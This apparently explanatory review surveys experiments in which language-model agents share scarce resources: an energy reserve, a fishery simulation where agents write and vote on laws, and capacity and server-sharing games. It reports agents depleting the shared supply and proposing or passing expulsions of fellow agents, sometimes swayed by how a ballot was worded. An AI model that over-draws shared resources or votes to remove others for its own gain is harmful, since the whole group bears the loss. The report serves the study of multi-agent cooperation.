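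| Ratio | Maximum yield (kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

Each figure averages ten runs of 24 rounds. For all three models, every run at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Another test raised both regrowth and demand, keeping the ratio at 1.2, and the gaps were even larger, between 0.63 and 0.72. Fast regrowth therefore protected the reserve only when it was fast relative to demand.

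### The same habit in plenty and in scarcity

The richer conditions could have produced these results even if the agents behaved no better in them. The rules stop an agent from requesting more than it lacks that night. Leaving aside wear on the reserve, the regrowth rule implies that if all four agents stored their own surplus and then requested everything they still needed, the reserve would settle at about 43 kWh at a ratio of 0.8. At 1.2, it would fall below half in round 5 and be almost empty by round 14.

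That calculation gives reserve gaps of about 0.32 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.58 at 1.2, close to Grok's measured 0.355 and 0.576. Grok's groups first emptied the reserve in round 14.3 on average. A single unchanging habit can therefore explain most of Grok's results, whether the reserve stayed healthy or collapsed. Abundance prevented over-use here by making the habit harmless, much as in the eco-evolutionary model, where restraint matters only within a certain range of growth rates.

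Over-drawing the reserve also differs from tagging a rival, because an agent that requests energy can't choose who will go short and doesn't see what the others request. When requests exceed the reserve, every agent receives the same fraction of what it asked for, so the whole group bears the loss, including the agent that caused it.

Most of that loss came late. At a ratio of 1.2, agents used at least 93 per cent of their expensive fallback grid power in rounds 13 to 24, so a twelve-round experiment would have missed nearly all of it.

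Even the good result at a ratio of exactly 1 may not last. Use reduces the reserve's capacity, which had shrunk by about 1.5 kWh in the GPT groups and 2.7 kWh in the Gemini groups by the end of the run. A loss of 1.5 kWh cuts the maximum yield from 11 to about 10.7 kWh, slightly less than the agents' shortfall. Only the 0.8 condition had enough slack to suggest lasting protection, because its faster growth rate would still leave a yield of 13.4 kWh after the same loss.

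### Depletion that the agents could have avoided

A group can avoid emptying the reserve even when the ratio is above 1. At 1.2, the agents' combined shortfall exceeds the maximum yield by 1.83 kWh, or about 0.46 kWh each. They could have closed this gap if each had switched off about 15 per cent of its 3 kWh of flexible night-time demand.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues checked this with two calculated benchmarks. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four agents that gives the group the best service over time. In the second, which economists call open access, each agent chooses the policy that is best for itself. Both benchmarks use the same reserve and possible actions that the models had, and both count fallback power as twice as costly as switching off demand.

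The outcome under open access depends on how much weight an agent gives to later rounds. If each round counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before, selfish agents preserve the reserve at every ratio, as the planner does. If each round counts for 90 per cent as much, they deplete the reserve, with gaps of 0.356 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.582 at 1.2. These weights compound, so service twelve rounds ahead counts for 54 per cent as much as service now at the 95 per cent weight, but only 28 per cent at the 90 per cent weight.

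The planner's result is good evidence that the groups could have avoided depletion, and the open-access result suggests that self-interest alone doesn't explain why they didn't. The language-model groups acted as selfish but impatient agents would, but this doesn't show that the models reasoned that way. Poor planning, a misunderstanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could have produced the same decline. The prompt told each agent to keep its own electricity running for as long as the run lasted and warned that heavy use would reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone. It didn't ask for cooperation, and the agents couldn't communicate.

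More reasoning helped only Gemini. Raising the reasoning effort at a ratio of 1.2 reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102, while the changes for GPT and Grok were small enough to be due to chance.

### When agents can take everything

The energy agents could ask only for what they lacked, but agents in GovSim, the fishery simulation on which much of this research builds, have no such limit. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) places five agents at a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish they leave each month double, up to that limit, and the agents can talk after each catch.

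Most of the 2024 models emptied the lake within a month or two, even though it was productive. Agents running Llama-3-70B or Claude 3 Haiku caught an average of 20 tons each over the whole run, a fifth of the first month's stock. GPT-4o did best, and its groups sustained the resource for all twelve months in 53.3 per cent of runs across the lake and two similar scenarios. A larger lake would not have lasted much longer with agents that took everything in the first month. Abundance protects a renewable supply only if a rule, a physical constraint or the agents' own restraint also limits demand.

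The balance of power between agents also affects how well the supply lasts. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents share a pool of money that starts at its maximum of 120 dollars and doubles each round up to that limit. Agents with equal power kept the pool near its maximum. Groups with unequal power ran it down earlier and more often under the same regrowth rule.

### Laws that helped mainly when fish were plentiful

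*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Gregory Rehm, September 2026) extends the fishery into GovSim-SelfGovern, in which agents starve if their catch and savings fall short. Agents can also write laws as short computer programs. The simulation tests each proposal on a copy of the game, the agents vote, and any law that wins a majority runs in every later round. A law can cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member.

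Rehm ran eight models five times each on three supply paths, with and without the power to make laws. The table shows the share of groups that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving. This share includes groups that expelled members.

| Supply path | Final sustainable catch | Catch needed | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady surplus | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Early surplus, later shortage | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
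| Fatal shortage | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

With a steady surplus, laws seem to have helped, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the difference suggests. A comparison of matched runs gives a p-value of .035, which rises to .211 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. Without laws, nearly half the groups failed even with 15 units to spare each round. Groups running Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and failed in all five runs, after an average of 2.6 rounds.

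GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all ten of its runs with a steady surplus. Its groups caught 70 per cent of the sustainable maximum, exactly the 35 units they needed. On the other two paths, it failed in all twenty runs, in round 8 when the shortage was mild and in round 7 when it was fatal. Its total catches there are close to what a group would take if it kept catching 35 units until the fish ran out. As with Grok's energy requests, a level of use that a rich supply could sustain exhausted a poorer one.

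### Early plenty as a test of postponement

The second supply path, in which the lake's capacity shrinks from 100 to 65, directly tests whether early abundance prevents harm or only delays it. To survive, a group has to save enough in the good rounds to cover the later shortage.

Only 2 of 40 groups survived without laws, and 2 of 40 survived with them. Laws did make the groups last longer, raising the average from 7.4 rounds to 8.6.

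A small shortage turns into a collapse within a few rounds. Suppose the lake holds 65 units and the group takes 35. The remaining 30 double to 60. The next catch leaves 25, which double to 50, and the one after that leaves 15, which double to 30. After these three catches, a group that started without savings can't get the 35 units it needs, even by taking every fish.

The harm was postponed for a different reason than in Harvest, where the agents' growing skill caused the shortage. Here, the designer reduced the supply on a schedule, and the models didn't change during a run. Because the harm was collapse and starvation, the result also doesn't show that early plenty delays fighting.

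### Voting to expel a member

Expulsion is the closest action to tagging in GovSim-SelfGovern, because it removes a rival and leaves more fish for the others. The next table counts proposals to expel someone, either immediately or under some later condition. Each row covers 40 runs. In the last row, the group starts with a shared treasury of 100 units, which it can distribute only by passing a law.

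| Supply | Proposals | Proposals to expel | Share | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady surplus | 852 | 117 | 14% | 3 |
| Early surplus, later shortage | 688 | 200 | 29% | 5 |
| Fatal shortage | 631 | 147 | 23% | 5 |
| Fatal shortage, with treasury | 824 | 49 | 6% | 5 |

Agents proposed expulsion less often when fish were plentiful, but they still did so in one of every seven bills, even though the lake could feed everyone. The counts don't separate punishments for overfishing from attempts to get rid of a competitor.

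The treasury had a larger effect. Once the lake has shrunk to its lowest capacity, the five agents are short by 7 units a round, and the treasury's 100 units would cover that shortfall for longer than the whole game. With the treasury, proposals to expel fell by two-thirds, and the number of groups that survived without starvation rose from 1 in 40 to 11 in 40. Ten of those eleven groups kept all five members. Both effects varied by model. All eleven successes came from Qwen 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, and Mistral Large 3 proposed expulsion more often with the treasury than without it.

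However, the treasury didn't reduce over-harvesting. Groups took more than the sustainable catch in 57.7 per cent of rounds without it and 57.3 per cent with it. Private or shared savings can therefore make agents less inclined to expel each other without reducing over-harvesting.

Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting also raised survival under fatal shortage to 27.5 per cent, but in the opposite way, as all eleven successful groups had reduced their membership.

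Without either of these changes, the agents nearly always rejected proposals to expel members. Under fatal shortage, voters saw a preview naming the members to be expelled for 118 proposals, and only two of these passed. Agents who would have been expelled voted in favour 6 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who would have stayed. Most of these proposals would have expelled at least two members.

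To isolate the effect of supply on willingness to expel, Rehm ran a separate test in which he gave the models the same law, which removed one named agent, and changed the paragraph describing the lake. He also varied who would leave and whether the prompt included an extra note about matters such as duty or harm. Averaged over these variations, and compared with when the lake had a surplus, approval was 18 percentage points higher when it could just support everyone and 50 points higher when it couldn't support all five.

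More votes to expel don't necessarily mean more hostility. Four agents need 28 units a round, exactly what the smallest lake can yield, so removing one agent could save the other four. With no extra note, agents accepted their own removal on 4 per cent of ballots under a surplus and 34 per cent under fatal shortage. Expulsion also needs a majority, whereas an agent in Gathering tags another on its own and for its own benefit.

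The way a ballot presents a law can affect votes more than the supply does. In another test, 8.3 per cent of voters approved an expulsion when the preview named the victim, and 54.7 per cent approved it when the expulsion would take effect only in a later crisis. When the victim was named, approval rose from 2.6 per cent under a surplus to 18.4 per cent under fatal shortage. The delayed version passed about half the time at every supply level, although two-thirds of the voters mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote.

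### Capacity that agents must share at the same moment

Some resources don't run down but can serve only a few users at once. In the game Johnson studied in March 2026, seven agents decide in every round whether to use a resource with a capacity of one to six users. If the users fit within that capacity, each gains a point and each of the other agents loses one. If too many try to use it, these payoffs are reversed.

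Each agent contains a small language model, such as GPT-2, that takes as input how many agents tried for the resource in recent rounds and predicts how many will try next. Outside code turns the prediction into a probability of trying, and learning changes only how far an agent follows or opposes its model's prediction. Johnson compared groups at five levels of sophistication. Agents at the lowest level choose at random, with a probability of trying equal to capacity divided by population. At the highest level, agents with different models learn from results and form groups with others that behave similarly.

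The random agents caused the fewest overloads when capacity was below about half the population. Above that point, the two most sophisticated kinds caused the fewest, with overload close to zero. The crossover came at the same point with 7, 11 and 15 agents.

Johnson attributes the crossover to the size of the blocs that the agents form, typically two blocs of three and one lone agent. A bloc of three exceeds a capacity of two but fits within a capacity of four. The random agents gain nothing from extra capacity because they try for the resource more often when capacity is higher. By the binomial formula, seven of them overload a capacity of two 32 per cent of the time and a capacity of five 36 per cent of the time. The crossover therefore depends partly on a baseline that does not improve with abundance.

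Overload in this game is a failure to take turns, not an attack on a rival. Johnson reports that under extreme scarcity, with room for only one agent, the most successful type won 84 per cent of rounds while the group overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent. An agent that uses the resource can't win an overloaded round, so nearly all of those wins must have come from holding back rather than seizing the resource.

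Larger models don't seem to avoid overloading a shared resource. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with commercial models in groups of three or four, using a resource with room for only one or two of them. Groups of larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 53.8 per cent for smaller models. Other settings also differed between the runs, so model size may not explain the whole gap. With three agents and room for one, random choice would have caused overload in only 26 per cent of rounds.

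Agents can also leave extra capacity unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested newer models in November 2026. Each agent has one job to complete on either of two servers before a deadline. One server has room for two jobs a round. The other fails and then recovers, with room for six jobs a round, but the status report still lists it as unavailable.

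In one test, nine jobs remained for the final round, and the servers could together have completed eight. The researchers showed the agents a record of a successful job on the recovered server. Agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 that also knew the server would stay up after recovering all chose it, so the group completed six jobs and left the other server idle. The group completed even fewer jobs when the researchers withheld the record. With the record, each agent had a six-in-nine chance of success, but any one of them could have guaranteed its own success by switching to the idle server.

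All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused after they shared the record. The researchers then gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. When agents in a group had different numbers, those running GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread across the two servers and completed more jobs than when they all had the same number.
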